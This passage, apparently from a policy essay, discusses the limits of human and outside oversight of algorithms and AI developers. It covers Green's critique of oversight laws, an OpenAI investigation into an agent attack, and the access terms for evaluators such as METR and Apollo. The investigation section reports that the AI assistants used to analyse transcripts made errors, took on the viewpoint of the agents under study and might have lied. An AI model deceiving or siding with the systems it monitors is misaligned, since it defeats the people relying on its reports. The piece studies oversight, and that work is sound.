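Many laws try to control algorithms by requiring a person to oversee their decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 40 such policies and concludes that people cannot do what the policies ask. The requirement can also do harm, because it lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for an algorithm's faults. In *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025), Green gives the example of people who review Gmail account bans, who have many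 cases and little time.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the human oversight they propose works. The public would review this justification through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. Good evidence would include how often reviewers stop harmful decisions and how often they stop good ones, since the difference between those rates shows whether reviewers can tell the two apart. Agencies could measure both by planting cases with known answers among the real ones.

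The investigators at OpenAI were experts, but they could not read all the evidence either. They had six days and more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that the assistants had lied, but they could not have done the work in time without them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Greenblatt later wrote about the lack of good approaches for overseeing many AI agents at once.

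Some checks did not depend on the assistants' judgement. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript they had. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. A judge who picked numbers at random from the NSA's alert list would have used the same method. Random sampling can show that evidence is nearly complete, but not that anyone has interpreted it correctly.

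### Who supplies the information and who can stop the work

OpenAI decided which dates the July investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. It first provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected itself, then a much fuller set after the investigators pointed out the gaps. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Investigators who need a company's invitation also have a reason to be tactful. These investigators stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

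In September Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff received office space and access to internal systems in October. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. This is a clear advance on a pilot earlier in 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which companies could withdraw without any announcement.

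UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Bank regulators also have legal powers, which allowed them to close Silicon Valley Bank, while METR can only publish its findings.

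Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom or closer ties to the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs permission to publish. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a company should evaluate it.

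OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

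Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Senator Wyden had no such right when Clapper gave a false answer in public.

Employees may hesitate to talk to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, Bolsin's and Bowen's experiences suggest that colleagues who believe the two will be less likely to raise an alarm.

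The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, combines several checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee hears from both the internal team and the auditor, and must ensure that the company fixes any problems. UBS's directors would have benefited from a second source of information like this. But the accord is voluntary, and it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

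| Arrangement | Who supplies the information | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| July incident investigation | OpenAI, with more data on request | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal systems and staff, with exclusions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI, within limits agreed with each assessor | OpenAI |
| White House accord | The company's own team and an outside auditor | The company, under its board committee |

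All four arrangements leave the decision to stop with the developer. Outsiders can influence that decision by publishing their findings, if customers, investors or legislators react. A company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become unwelcome, much as Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Illinois has passed a law that makes audits compulsory from 2028, which removes the option of ending audits for the developers it covers. An audit requirement does not by itself let anyone halt a dangerous system, so the law's effect will depend on what happens to a company that fails one.
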